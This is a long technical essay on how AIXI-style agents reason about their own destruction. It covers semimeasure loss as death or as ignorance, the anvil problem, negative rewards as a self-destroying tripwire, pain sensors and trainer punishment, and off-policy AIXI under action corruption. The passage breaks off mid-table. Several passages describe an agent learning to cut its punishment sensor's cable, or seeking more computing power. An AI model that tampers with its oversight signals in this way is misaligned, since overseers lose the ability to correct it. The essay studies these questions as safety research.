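Suppose that, once the robot has dropped the anvil, an environment assigns probability 0.60 to an image of a crushed server, 0.37 to a black image and 0 to everything else. These probabilities sum to 0.97, so the environment's loss is 0.03. AIXI's own loss, $L_\xi$, is the average of its hypotheses' losses, weighted by their current weights. If hypotheses on which no further percept arrives hold 2% of the weight, and all the others assign probability 1 to one arriving, then $L_\xi$ is 0.02.

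Martin and colleagues interpret this number as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. On their definition, an agent dies at time $t$ if the environment returns no percept $e_t$. The agent's policy accepts only histories that end with a percept (apart from the empty one at the start), so without $e_t$ the agent takes no further actions. The definition is very general, because for any sequence of death probabilities, infinitely many environments have exactly those losses.

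This corrects one step of the anvil argument. A hypothesis can represent AIXI's choices ending when an anvil lands on a certain box, because its program can stop producing output at that moment. But it cannot represent that the choices end because the box was making them. Some branches of AIXI's plans can therefore end early, but the same decision rule makes the choices, undamaged, on every branch that continues.

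The value AIXI assigns to a history that ends early depends on which formula is used. AIXI's original formula multiplies the total reward up to the last cycle by the probability of the complete history, so a history that ends early contributes nothing, not even the rewards already received. If an agent is certain of a reward of 1 now and has an even chance of surviving to collect a second and last reward of 1, the original formula gives $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. A recursive formula, which counts each reward as it arrives, gives $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. Martin and colleagues use the recursive formula.

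### Death as a permanent reward of 0

One could also define death as a trap in which the same percept repeats for ever, like the blackout in the robot example. Martin and colleagues prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, an end of percepts is equivalent to a trap with reward 0.

The proof starts with any environment $\mu$ and builds a second environment $\mu'$ that never stops. The second environment has one extra percept, the death-percept, which carries a reward of 0. Wherever $\mu$ has a loss of $L$, $\mu'$ gives probability $L$ to the death-percept, which repeats forever once it appears. All other probabilities stay the same, so the probabilities in $\mu'$ add up to 1. Every policy has the same value in both environments because the extra histories in $\mu'$ add only rewards of 0.

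An agent like AIXI thus behaves as if death gave a reward of 0 on every cycle, although nobody programmed that value into it. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it.

Suppose that dropping the anvil would bring a total reward of 10 if percepts continued and 0 if they stopped, while leaving it alone would bring 9.7. If AIXI assigns probability $p$ to percepts stopping, its expected reward for dropping the anvil is $10(1-p)$. This exceeds 9.7 when $p$ is below 0.03, so AIXI then drops the anvil. An agent that can represent an end of percepts and assigns it a reward of 0 may still destroy its server for a gain of 0.3.

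The fixed value of 0 also makes AIXI sensitive to a constant $c$ added to every reward. In most reinforcement learning, this changes no decision, because every policy gains equally. In an environment that can stop, the agent collects the constant only while it is alive, so a policy's value rises by $c$ times the number of cycles the agent can expect to live through. The table applies this to the anvil, with 100 cycles left.

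| Change to every reward | Drop, percepts continue | Drop, percepts stop | Leave the anvil alone | AIXI drops it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 9.7 | $p$ is below 3% |
| Add 1 | 110 | 0 | 109.7 | $p$ is below 0.27% |
| Subtract 0.2 | −10 | 0 | −10.3 | always |

An agent that receives a large bonus each cycle cares about little except staying alive, but if each cycle instead carries a large enough deduction, the agent looks for a way to die.

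Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, the agent that knows its true environment, never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death if no reward is negative and some other action has a value above 0. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. To avoid this dependence on the reward range, a designer can add an explicit death-state and choose its reward, which then shifts along with the other rewards.

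### A proposal for an agent that destroys itself

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use a negative reward range as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI before it becomes dangerous. Existing tripwire proposals require someone to specify a condition that the AI must not violate, and Martin and colleagues doubt that any such condition could withstand a sufficiently intelligent AI. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, and would therefore never improve itself to the point of superintelligence. They connect this idea with the problem of agents that resist being switched off, but don't analyze it fully.

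They name two problems. The first is that a suicidal agent is a safety risk in itself. For example, if the quickest way to end the agent's percepts is to blow up the building, its rewards include no penalty for doing so while people are inside. The second is that giving the agent a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

The proposal also relies on theorems about AIμ, which knows exactly which actions would end its percepts. AIXI would have to find out by trying, and it can observe only failed attempts, each of which makes it more confident that the method does not work.

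### What AIXI learns by surviving

The same one-sided evidence affects an AIXI that receives positive rewards and tries to survive. If its true environment has no semimeasure loss, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death correctly falls to 0 over time. Martin and colleagues prove that the estimate also falls to 0 in a dangerous environment.

The reason is that every risky environment $\mu$ has a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, in which the percepts keep the same relative probabilities but are scaled up to sum to 1. If $\mu$ is computable, AIXI's hypothesis class also contains the twin. Suppose the true environment has a 1% risk of death at every step. It then gives each percept only 0.99 times the probability that the twin does, so every percept that arrives multiplies the odds of the risky world against the safe one by 0.99. After 100 steps the odds have fallen to $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37,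 of their starting value, and after 1,000 steps to about 0.00004.

If AIXI had only these two hypotheses and began with equal confidence in each, it would first estimate the risk at 0.5% per step. Its estimate would fall to 0.27% after 100 steps and to less than 0.01% after 500. The real risk would stay at 1% per step, and AIμ would estimate it correctly throughout.

No observation can raise the odds of the risky world, because the only event that would favour it over its twin is the agent's own death, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. If researchers started a thousand copies of the agent in the risky world, about 366 would still be running after 100 steps, and all of them would have grown more confident that they were safe. The researchers could work out the true risk by counting the 634 or so dead copies, but a survivor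 that knows only its own history cannot, so its mistake is reasonable.

For computable environments, the theorem bounds the difference between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin. The expected sum of the squared differences over all steps is at most $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$, which is finite, so the differences must shrink to 0. An agent that faces a constant 1% risk of death at each step has probability 0 of surviving forever to reach this limit, but the odds begin to shrink with the first percept.

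Like Hutter's convergence result, the theorem covers only the actions that AIXI actually takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff, where AIXI has two possible actions. One is always safe and always produces the same percept. The other is to jump, which is certain to end the percepts. An AIXI that starts out assigning a high enough probability to the jump being deadly never jumps. While it keeps to the safe action, the deadly world and a harmless one would produce the same percepts, so their relative odds never change. This AIXI becomes sure that it will go on living but still believes that the jump could kill it. Martin and colleagues note the irony that an agent becomes certain that it is immortal only by taking deadly risks and surviving them.

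Similarly, a robot that starts with $p$ at 4%, above the threshold of 3%, leaves the anvil alone, and waiting does not lower its estimate. Dangers that the robot cannot avoid, however, can lower $p$. Suppose that the laboratory has frequent power surges, each with a 1% chance of destroying the server. Every surge that the robot survives adds weight to hypotheses on which nothing that happens to the server can end the robot's percepts, and on those hypotheses the anvil is harmless too. An AIXI that has survived many surges may therefore be more likely to drop the anvil than one that has faced few.

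### Is an ending too complicated to expect?

Much therefore depends on the prior weight AIXI gives to hypotheses in which its experience ends. Bensinger argues that this weight would be very low because such hypotheses are more complex. In his dialogue, Xia proposes giving AIXI's hypotheses an instruction to halt, or a DEATH symbol that only more DEATH symbols may follow. Bensinger replies that a machine that can print 0, print 1 or halt is more complicated than one that can only print 0 or 1. However much AIXI has experienced, he says, the simplest program that fits its experience will not include a rule that has never applied.

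Xia objects that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, it is natural to expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger grants this, but answers that AIXI's history at the edge of a cliff would look nothing like a countdown. In that history, every run of zeros eventually gave way to a 1, and every punishment stopped. He asks the reader to imagine a morning of bizarre toaster accidents, and then to judge how likely it is that one more attempt at toast will end the universe. He thinks AIXI would assign its own death about the same probability.

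If Bensinger is right about complexity, even a small difference can decide whether AIXI drops the anvil. Suppose two hypotheses agree on everything AIXI has seen and differ only in what follows the anvil. If the one in which its experience stops takes $n$ more bits to describe, AIXI gives it a probability of $1/(2^n+1)$. With five extra bits, this is 3.03%, just over the threshold, and AIXI leaves the anvil alone. With six, fewer than a computer normally uses to store one typed letter, it is 1.5%, and AIXI drops the anvil.

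A program probably doesn't always need extra code to stop, though. The argument about the halt instruction applies to Xia's modified AIXI, but in standard AIXI a program can stop producing output by getting stuck in a loop, with no special symbol or instruction. In a comment, Wyeth accepts that the probability of this approaches 0 in the long run, in line with the theorem about survivors, but adds that an ending could still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

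Cyan, the statistician, went further and reversed the argument, arguing that a program that describes the whole world by the same physical laws needs extra bits to exempt one computer from them and predict that percepts will continue after that computer is destroyed. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every hypothesis must single out the computer anyway, because it has to specify which part of the world AIXI's percepts come from. Cyan answered that AIXI can learn from its data where its percepts come from, but nothing in the data supports an exemption from physics.

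To illustrate Cyan's point, suppose a program simulates the physics of the laboratory and follows the rule "wait for the next signal on this wire, then print it". When the anvil cuts the wire, no signal comes and the program waits forever. This ending adds no bits to the program's length, because it follows from the rule that produced all the earlier percepts. If the rule is instead "print the voltage on this wire at every tick", the program prints zeros from then on. If a reading of zero also means a reward of 0, AIXI values the two outcomes equally. A program that went on printing pleasant images would need an extra rule specifying their source.

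Bensinger's argument is strong for a young AIXI whose best programs only summarise patterns in its camera images, but much weaker for an experienced AIXI whose best programs simulate the equipment that delivers those images. No theorem shows which kind of program has more weight when AIXI considers an action that could end its experience, and the choice of reference machine can easily change their relative weight by six bits.

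### The loss as ignorance

Equating semimeasure loss with death is open to question. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give this interpretation a formal basis by proving that each environment determines exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories in which the loss at a history is the probability that the history ends there. But they know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They consider it just as natural to say that the program has stopped producing predictions while the world goes on.

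On this view, a hypothesis with a loss of 3% assigns 97% of its probability to definite predictions and leaves the rest unassigned. It represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, each of which spreads the missing 3% over the possible continuations in a different way.

An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for turning them into a single value. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set allows. The agent in effect assumes that the missing probability falls on the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value that death had before, so the two interpretations give every policy the same value.

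They come apart when the lowest reward is not 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is an even chance that no percept arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ counts with a weight of $2^{-t}$. An agent that always chooses action 1 has a value of 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its $t$-th percept with probability $2^{-t}$, so if the loss means death its value is

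$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}$$

and action 1 is the better choice. If the loss means ignorance, the agent still expects something after the predictions run out, and the worst it can receive is 1 per cycle. The predictions run out in cycle $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, and a reward of 1 per cycle from then on is worth $2^{1-t}$. This adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, and always choosing action 2 now beats always choosing action 1.

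Interpreting the missing probability as ignorance also removes the effect of the reward range. When a designer adds a constant to every reward, the worst continuation gains the constant too, so no decision changes. If the lowest possible reward in the anvil example was originally 0, the threshold is 3% in every row of the table. An agent with negative rewards no longer treats the missing probability as an escape, because that probability now stands for receiving the lowest reward forever. The self-destroying agent that Martin and colleagues proposed would therefore lose its reason to destroy itself.

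Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that the pessimism is justified. Ignorance about what comes next is not in itself a reason to expect the worst, and they suggest that one could instead look for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability. The best-known method, Solomonoff normalisation, roughly excludes any program that has stopped making predictions and scales up the rest. This would be the most dangerous choice for the robot, because hypotheses on which the anvil ends everything would not affect the value of dropping it. That value would be the full 10, and AIXI would drop the anvil even if it gave such hypotheses 90% of the weight.

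### An ending without a link to the hardware

None of these treatments connects the loss to AIXI's hardware. Bensinger made a version of this point in his exchange with Cyan, writing that even a program that halts does not really predict a world without AIXI. It is closer to predicting that everything, including AIXI, ends. Another commenter, cromulented, added that watching an anvil destroy an identical machine would not help AIXI understand death, because AIXI's own percepts would continue and the event would be one more of them.

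The robot in the laboratory shows that a program can model the destruction of AIXI's hardware without predicting an end to AIXI's experience. Suppose two programs simulate the same room in the same detail. The camera program prints the signal as it leaves the robot's camera, and passes AIXI's actions directly to the robot's motors. The server program prints the signal as it arrives on the server's input wire. The two signals are identical through months of ordinary work, so no evidence favours either program. After the anvil falls, the server program has nothing to print, but the camera program continues to print images of the broken server, and its simulated robot still responds to AIXI's actions.

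An AIXI that favours the camera program will protect the camera but treat the server like any other object. One that favours the server program will protect the server, but only to preserve the wire. If engineers proposed to leave the wire in place and swap the processor for one that ran a different program, this AIXI would predict that its percepts would continue and that it would still choose the actions.

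## Whether a dualistic agent can learn to protect its hardware

Marcus Hutter doubts that the anvil problem would matter in practice. Cole Wyeth, who has discussed it with him, reports that Hutter has always insisted AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. For much of history people believed they had an immaterial soul, which made them dualists too, and they mostly did fine. Wyeth summarised the reasoning in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*. An agent sees itself act through its own camera, much as someone writing a note sees their own hand. AIXI does not try to explain its own choices, but it looks for regularities in their consequences. It will therefore build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

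That exception matters because it is the part the anvil would crush. The laboratory robot would learn about its arm and camera by watching itself work long before it learned anything about the server.

Bensinger had already used a comparison with human dualists to argue against AIXI. Some people who believe in an afterlife think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction frees it. The commenter V_V answered that religious people still wear helmets where things might fall on them and go to hospital when they are ill, so this belief hardly affects their decisions. Another commenter attributed this caution to religious bans on suicide, but V_V replied that such bans do not explain why they wear helmets.

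### What pain adds

Pain helped human dualists protect their bodies, whatever they believed about their souls, but AIXI lacks this help. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on slow but reliable signals that correct faster and less reliable learning, describes people who cannot feel pain. Some are born this way, and others lose the ability when leprosy or diabetes deadens their nerves. They run on broken legs or jump off roofs to impress their friends, and the injuries they fail to notice can eventually kill them.

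People who cannot feel pain still know that they have bodies. Bensinger suggested that humans avoid dropping anvils on their heads because they reason as physical parts of the world, but the medical cases indicate that without pain, such reasoning is often not enough to protect them.

The essay also describes an attempt by Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy patients, to replace pain with gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had immediate benefits. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. The essay concludes that pain works because people cannot turn it off and have to weigh it against the benefits of every plan.

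AIXI's designers have to specify how it gets its rewards anyway, so they could connect sensors that lower the reward when something strikes or overheats the machine. One reader of Wyeth's account objected that it would be hard to explain to AIXI what "its body" is. Wyeth answered that nobody would need to. The engineers decide where the sensors go, and AIXI can learn to avoid the signal long before it learns what the signal means.

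Suppose the engineers attach a sensor to the server's casing and let the robot bump the casing a few times. AIXI learns that harder knocks reduce its reward more, and it predicts that a falling anvil would reduce it a great deal. In the earlier example, dropping the anvil would bring a total reward of 10, and leaving it alone would bring 9.7. AIXI will therefore put the anvil down if it expects the impact to reduce its reward by more than 0.3, even if it gives no weight to the possibility that its percepts will stop.

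### Training by reward and punishment

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes replacing pain with a human trainer who watches AIXI and presses a button to reward or punish it. The trainer lowers the reward as AIXI starts to lift the anvil above its head, or rewards it for each step away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI doesn't need to understand death, only to predict that certain acts lead to low reward. Xia expects AIXI to generalise well, so that after encountering eight deadly things that each brought more punishment as it came closer, it should have no trouble with a ninth.

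Bensinger replies that AIXI would be learning to predict its trainers, so it would come to avoid what they think is deadly rather than what actually is. If a danger were so unusual that AIXI expected its trainers to overlook it, AIXI would expect no punishment and would have no reason to avoid it. Parents overlook dangers too, but a child can apply what it knows about bodies to a danger its parents never thought of. AIXI can do this only if something in its experience has raised the probability it assigns to a blackout.

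He also doubts that small, brief punishments can teach fear of a permanent loss. Suppose that AIXI earns 0.5 per cycle with 1,000 cycles left. It gives probability $p$ to a hypothesis on which jumping off a cliff raises its reward to 1 per cycle, and otherwise expects its reward to stay the same. Jumping then has an expected gain of $500p$, which an expected punishment of 3 outweighs only when $p$ is below 0.6%. To deter AIXI however high $p$ is, the expected punishment would have to reach 500, which is all the reward it would earn by not jumping. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the trainers could impose that loss only by withholding all reward for the full 1,000 cycles, so they could never demonstrate it to an agent they still wanted to use.

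Xia replies that the punishments could grow steeply towards the edge, so that AIXI extrapolates to a huge one beyond it. The extrapolated punishment cannot be infinite, because even a remote chance of an infinite loss would outweigh every other consideration. Bensinger grants that a very large finite punishment might keep AIXI alive, but warns that avoiding it could come to dominate everything AIXI does.

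How serious this is depends on $p$. The robot's experience may give it no reason to expect a prize at the bottom of the cliff, and the simplest prediction from a steadily falling reward is that it will keep falling. Trainers therefore only have to outweigh the gains that AIXI's history makes plausible. That is feasible in a laboratory but harder in work such as mountain rescue, one of Bensinger's examples, where the agent has to go near cliffs and the difference between a useful step and a fatal one may be small.

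Bensinger's third objection concerns what happens when the trainers leave. AIXI notices that a hand moves towards the button before each punishment, and suspects that there would be no punishment without the hand. A good reasoner would test this by walking to the edge alone, and would find that it was right. An automatic sensor solves this problem because it works whether or not anyone is watching. But AIXI can then learn that the sensor lowers its reward, which gives it the same reason to cut the cable that Brand's patients had to switch off their shocks. The sensor therefore protects the server only as long as AIXI cannot easily tamper with it.

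AIXI also can't learn from being punished for tampering with its recent memories if it forgets having done so. Trainers can punish the actions that lead up to tampering, as Xia suggests, but they again need to know in advance which acts are dangerous.

Xia's more extravagant idea is to start AIXI in a simulated hell. An AIXI that remembered terrible experiences from before it had a body might expect to return to them if it lost the body, and so behave as if it feared death. Bensinger objects that this false belief might distort AIXI's expectations about other things. AIXI might also examine the evidence and correctly conclude that some people had once put it in a hell chamber, which has no bearing on what an anvil would do to it.

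### An agent on several machines

The commenter itaibn0 proposed a case in which AIXI could learn about its own destruction one machine at a time. In this case, AIXI runs on machines in several cities, which share all their data and act as a single agent. When something destroys one machine, AIXI gets a blank in place of that machine's observations and can no longer act in that city. The question is whether it would still be careless about losing all of them.

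Another commenter, lmm, asked why the agent would care. It would learn that wrecking a certain building in New York makes New York look black, but lmm did not see how it would conclude from this that its goals were less likely to be met. AIXI's goal is reward, however, so a lower total is enough reason for it to avoid wrecking the building. As itaibn0 replied, even an agent with an accurate view of its place in the world has no reason to preserve machines whose loss would not set back its goals.

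Suppose AIXI has five machines, each with its own camera and arm, and each earns a reward of 0.1 per cycle. Accidents destroy three of them, and AIXI's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A short program fits this history by setting the reward to 0.1 times the number of working machines. It predicts a reward of 0 when none are left, and a program that predicted a higher reward would need an exception for the last machine. AIXI has therefore learned to guard its last machine without any concept of itself.

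But what AIXI learns depends on how the engineers divided up the work. In the laboratory, the server does the computing and the robot has the camera and the arm. Suppose the engineers guard against accidents by installing five servers that all run the same calculation, so that any one of them can control the robot. When one server fails, AIXI's percepts do not change. After four failures, AIXI has good evidence that losing a server makes no difference. The simplest extrapolation is that losing the fifth makes none either, so AIXI would learn that its hardware is expendable.

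itaibn0 assumed that the communication cables always stay intact. If someone could cut them, the agent would split into several, and itaibn0 did not claim to know whether it would then learn to behave sensibly.

### An agent that watches its twin

AIXI would learn little from just seeing its twin destroyed, because its own percepts would continue. A commenter called matheist described a richer scenario, in which several copies of AIXItl share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each has a socket through which it can read the others' observations and rewards. After some years, one of them might find that the shortest program for all this data treats its own percepts and everyone else's the same way. If an anvil then lands on one machine and the others read garbage from its socket, they have a reason to avoid anvils.

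The socket makes the difference because it adds the twin's percepts to what AIXI has to predict. Suppose describing how the equipment delivers percepts to a machine takes 1,000 bits. Separate descriptions for AIXI and its twin would take 2,000 bits. One shared description, with 20 bits to indicate which stream belongs to which machine, takes 1,020. The simplicity prior therefore favours the shared description by a factor of $2^{980}$. Under that description, an anvil will do to AIXI's percepts whatever it does to the twin's.

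Bensinger argues that AIXI could never draw direct inferences from its twin's computations to its own. An exact model of the twin is too large to fit among AIXItl's hypotheses, but the surviving agents need only a rough model of how the twin behaves and a rule for how an anvil affects the signals on a wire, which can be very short. The dead machine's socket must also give a low reward. If it gave random numbers with a high average, the survivors would associate the twin's destruction with high reward.

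AIXI cannot infer in this way that it could lose the ability to choose, as its twin did. It can explain the twin's actions as the output of a chip, but it has to treat its own actions as free, so the description it shares with the twin covers only percepts. It would need evidence from its own case to learn that its actions can go wrong.

### When something interferes with the agent's choices

That evidence could come from harmless tampering. Xia suggests sticking a magnet to "fuse #32" so that AIXI can see its right arm slow down. Wyeth points out that people can put electrodes into human brains, see behaviour change, and infer that their own thinking is physical. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could make the same discovery, until they found that they were using different definitions of what it does after interference.

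A magnet near the chip might cause action corruption, where the action carried out differs from the one the agent's rule selected. The history then contains an action that AIXI would not have chosen. AIXI's definition does not fully cover such off-policy histories, because a policy maximises expected reward if it does the right thing in every situation it can get itself into, whatever it would do elsewhere. Wyeth and Hutter mention in a footnote to their work on embedded agents that the formula for AIXI's actions may technically be ignored off-policy.

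The standard way to fill the gap is to leave the corrupted actions in the history and choose the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to a person who watches a friend play a video game badly, seeing the screen and the buttons the friend presses, and then takes over the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game. Similarly, AIXI treats bad actions in its history as poor play and learns nothing about what caused them.

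Ordinary learning programs can have the same weakness. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a collection of small test worlds, including one where a flask of whisky stands on the way to a gold coin. The coin gives a reward of 50. Drinking the whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. A standard method called Q-learning estimates the value of a move as its immediate reward plus the value of the best move available afterwards, even if the agent may fail to make that best move. It therefore values the walk from the flask to the coin as if the whisky had no effect on the agent's moves.

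Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if nothing altered its moves, provided that it keeps trying every move in every state. They note that such learners will not detect and avoid self-damage. In a smaller version of the whisky world, Q-learning learned to drink, but a method that values each move by the moves actually carried out afterwards learned to walk around the flask.

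*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the whisky world to test agents that get a one-bit danger signal, which is about the simplest form of artificial pain. The agents read a description that lists the whisky as an "item" worth 5 and doesn't mention random moves, so they have to discover the danger from experience. As with Xia's button, somebody still has to decide when to send the signal.

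Langlois and Everitt describe a remedy that needs no extra signal, in which designers record the move that Q-learning selected instead of the one carried out. The effect of the whisky would then be part of how the world responds to a move, so Q-learning would take it into account and avoid the flask. Wyeth's proposal for AIXI applies the same idea.

### An AIXI that recomputes its past choices

Wyeth's revised agent, off-policy AIXI, ignores the record of which actions were carried out. Before each new choice, it works out from the beginning what AIXI would have selected:

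1. It applies AIXI's rule to the empty history and gets the first action, $a^*_1$.
2. It pairs $a^*_1$ with the percept that actually arrived, $e_1$, and applies the rule again to get $a^*_2$.
3. It continues in this way up to the present cycle, always using its own recomputed actions together with the real percepts.
4. It treats the result as its history and takes the action that AIXI would take next.

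The recomputation requires a fixed way of breaking ties, so that AIXI's rule gives exactly one action for each history. It makes the $t$-th choice take roughly $t$ times as long, but a nearly optimal version of AIXI remains as computable as before.

The agent can still find out what its body did, because it sees the result. If the camera shows the arm moving left in a cycle for which the recomputed choice is "right", AIXI looks for a short program that predicts when such mismatches happen. Wyeth suspects that people work in much the same way. They remember the words they heard themselves say and the movements they saw their hands make, but may have no separate memory of the decisions behind them.

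Suppose moving the arm right earns a reward of 1 and moving it left earns 0, so AIXI always selects "right". Engineers hold a small magnet near its chip for three cycles, and each time the arm goes left. One hypothesis is that the magnet does nothing and the arm slips the wrong way in 1% of cycles. A second is that the magnet sends the arm left nine times out of ten, whatever AIXI selects. The second hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe, so it starts out 1,024 times less probable.

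| | Standard extension | Off-policy AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the history | Left | Right |
| What the camera shows | The arm going left | The arm going left |
| How far each such cycle favours "the magnet interferes" | Hardly at all | By a factor of 90 |
| Odds that the magnet interferes, after three cycles | Still about 1 to 1,000 | About 700 to 1 |

The standard extension records a left action followed by a left movement, which both hypotheses predict. Off-policy AIXI instead records the action it selected, "right", followed by a left movement. The second hypothesis gave this a probability of 0.9 and the first gave it 0.01, which gives the factor of 90.

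Now the robot can hold a magnetised tool next to its chip for an extra reward of 0.2 per cycle. The standard version expects to earn about 1.2 and takes the tool. Off-policy AIXI expects only about 0.3, because the arm would go right one time in ten, so it leaves the tool alone and keeps earning about 1.

### The theorem

Wyeth proves that this works in general for a certain kind of interference. Let $f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a_i, e_{<i})$ be the probability that the action $a'_i$ is carried out when the agent selects $a_i$, given the earlier percepts and the actions carried out so far. In the magnet example, $f$ gives probability 0.9 to "left" when the magnet is near and the agent selects "right". For any environment $\mu$, define a second environment that has the interference built into it:

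$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a_i,\,e_{<i})$$

The actions $a$ are those the agent selects, and the sum covers everything that might be carried out in their place. Write $\pi$ for ordinary AIXI, $\pi_{\text{off}}$ for the revised version, and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ for the revised version with its actions corrupted by $f$. If $P^{\pi}_{\mu}(e_{1:t})$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ receives the percepts $e_{1:t}$ in environment $\mu$, the theorem is equivalent to

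$$P^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}(e_{1:t}) \;=\; P^{\,\pi}_{\mu_f}(e_{1:t})$$

Off-policy AIXI with a magnet at its chip has the same experiences, with the same probabilities, as an ordinary AIXI that nobody tampers with, playing a game in which magnets sometimes reverse the controls, so the two earn the same expected reward. In Wyeth's version of the story, a friend in another room hacks into the console and changes some of your button presses, and you experience the changes as part of how the game behaves.

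The proof relies on the fact that off-policy AIXI's choices depend only on its percepts. For a given sequence of percepts, it therefore always selects the same actions $a^*$, however the interference changed its earlier actions. Substituting $a^*$ into the corrupted agent's probabilities and summing over all the actions that might have been carried out gives the definition of $\mu_f$. The proof fails for the standard extension because its later choices depend on the corrupted actions in its record.

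If $f$ is computable, $\mu_f$ belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class whenever $\mu$ does, and AIXI can learn it like any other environment. Wyeth takes the theorem to mean that off-policy AIXI deals with computable action corruption optimally. This is optimal only in the sense that AIXI is. The theorem holds for any deterministic policy, and off-policy AIXI inherits all of AIXI's weaknesses, including that it depends on the prior and can fall into traps before it learns where they are.

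### From magnets to anvils

The theorem does not cover anvils, so Wyeth addresses them with an informal argument. Before giving AIXI control of anything powerful, engineers let it gather data about the world while they tamper harmlessly with its chips. The tampering follows the laws of physics, so an AIXI that has learned those laws needs few extra bits to describe how magnets, heat or loose wires corrupt its actions. The same short description implies that crushing the chips would corrupt its actions permanently, and perhaps leave it with a reward of 0 forever. AIXI would then strongly prefer not to crush them.

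AIXI would still not believe that its choices come from the chips. It would expect to go on selecting actions after the anvil fell, though none would have any effect. In the robot example, this is the blackout, to which AIXI gave probability $q$. AIXI will protect the server if $q$ is greater than $p$, the probability of finding a better source of reward. Wyeth's proposal thus gives AIXI a way to raise $q$ without a fatal experiment, which Bensinger doubted it could do.

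Nobody has proved that $q$ would rise far enough. Generalizing from magnets to anvils depends on the physical description being simpler than one in which small disturbances corrupt AIXI's actions but total destruction does not. Cyan's argument that an exemption from physics requires extra bits supports this, provided that AIXI's best programs simulate the hardware in some detail. An AIXI that had seen only three magnets might learn a rule that applies only to magnets.

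AIXI might also learn too much and conclude that its choices never have any effect and that it is only a passive observer, since physics determines what its chips do at all times. Wyeth expects the evidence to count against this, so that the agent "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will". As long as nobody interferes, predicting the chips' output from physics is very hard, whereas recomputing the choice gives the right answer every time. Hypotheses on which the choice controls the arm will therefore predict better in ordinary conditions and worse near a magnet.

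The argument also works only if the engineers can meet two conditions. First, AIXI has to see what its body does, since it can't learn from a mismatch that never shows up in its percepts. (The theorem holds without this condition.) Second, some form of tampering has to change AIXI's actions without doing lasting harm. Both conditions seem achievable for a robot in a laboratory, but they require the sort of supervision that Cyan's children needed.

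A harder condition is that the machine must run a very good approximation of AIXI. A real computer could recompute its past choices only approximately, and if it had gained computing power since making them, the new approximation would be better than the original. It might then find that many of its old actions differ from what it would choose now, and count them as corrupted. It could conclude that extra computing power reduces corruption, and start to seek more computing power. Wyeth has not been able to prove whether this would happen.

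Finally, the theorem covers interference with the actions that AIXI sends out, and assumes that the rule selecting them stays intact. The recomputation needs a correct memory of every percept and an unaltered copy of AIXI's rule. A magnet that erased part of the memory or changed the rule would damage the process that is supposed to detect interference, so the agent might find no mismatch. Off-policy AIXI can learn that its choices may stop taking effect, but it still plans as if nothing could change how it makes them. Wyeth nevertheless expects that both off-policy AIXI and Self-AIXI, a related agent that predicts its own actions, would avoid destroying themselves in practice if engineers gave them some guidance early on.

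## Other mistakes that follow from leaving oneself out

An agent that plans as AIXI does assumes that its current decision rule will make all its later choices, so it misjudges any event that changes that rule, for better or worse. Destroying its own server is the extreme case of this error.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define the error formally. In their model, each action both does something in the world and selects the policy that will act in the next cycle. The agent need not intend the second effect. One of their examples is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. What they call an ignorant agent values an action as if its present policy $\pi$ would make every later choice. A realistic agent uses the policy $\pi'$ that the action will leave in place. If $r$ is the next reward, $h'$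 the history after it and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards, the two values are

$$Q_{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\bigr]\qquad Q_{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\bigr]$$

Everitt and colleagues say that agents with a dualistic world view are typically ignorant in this sense. Such an agent overvalues actions that make its policy worse and undervalues those that improve it. Suppose a machine plans like AIXI but has limited computing power. It earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle, has 100 cycles left, does not discount future rewards, and has no experience of the events in the table.

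| Option | Total it predicts | Total it would get | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 50 | 50 | |
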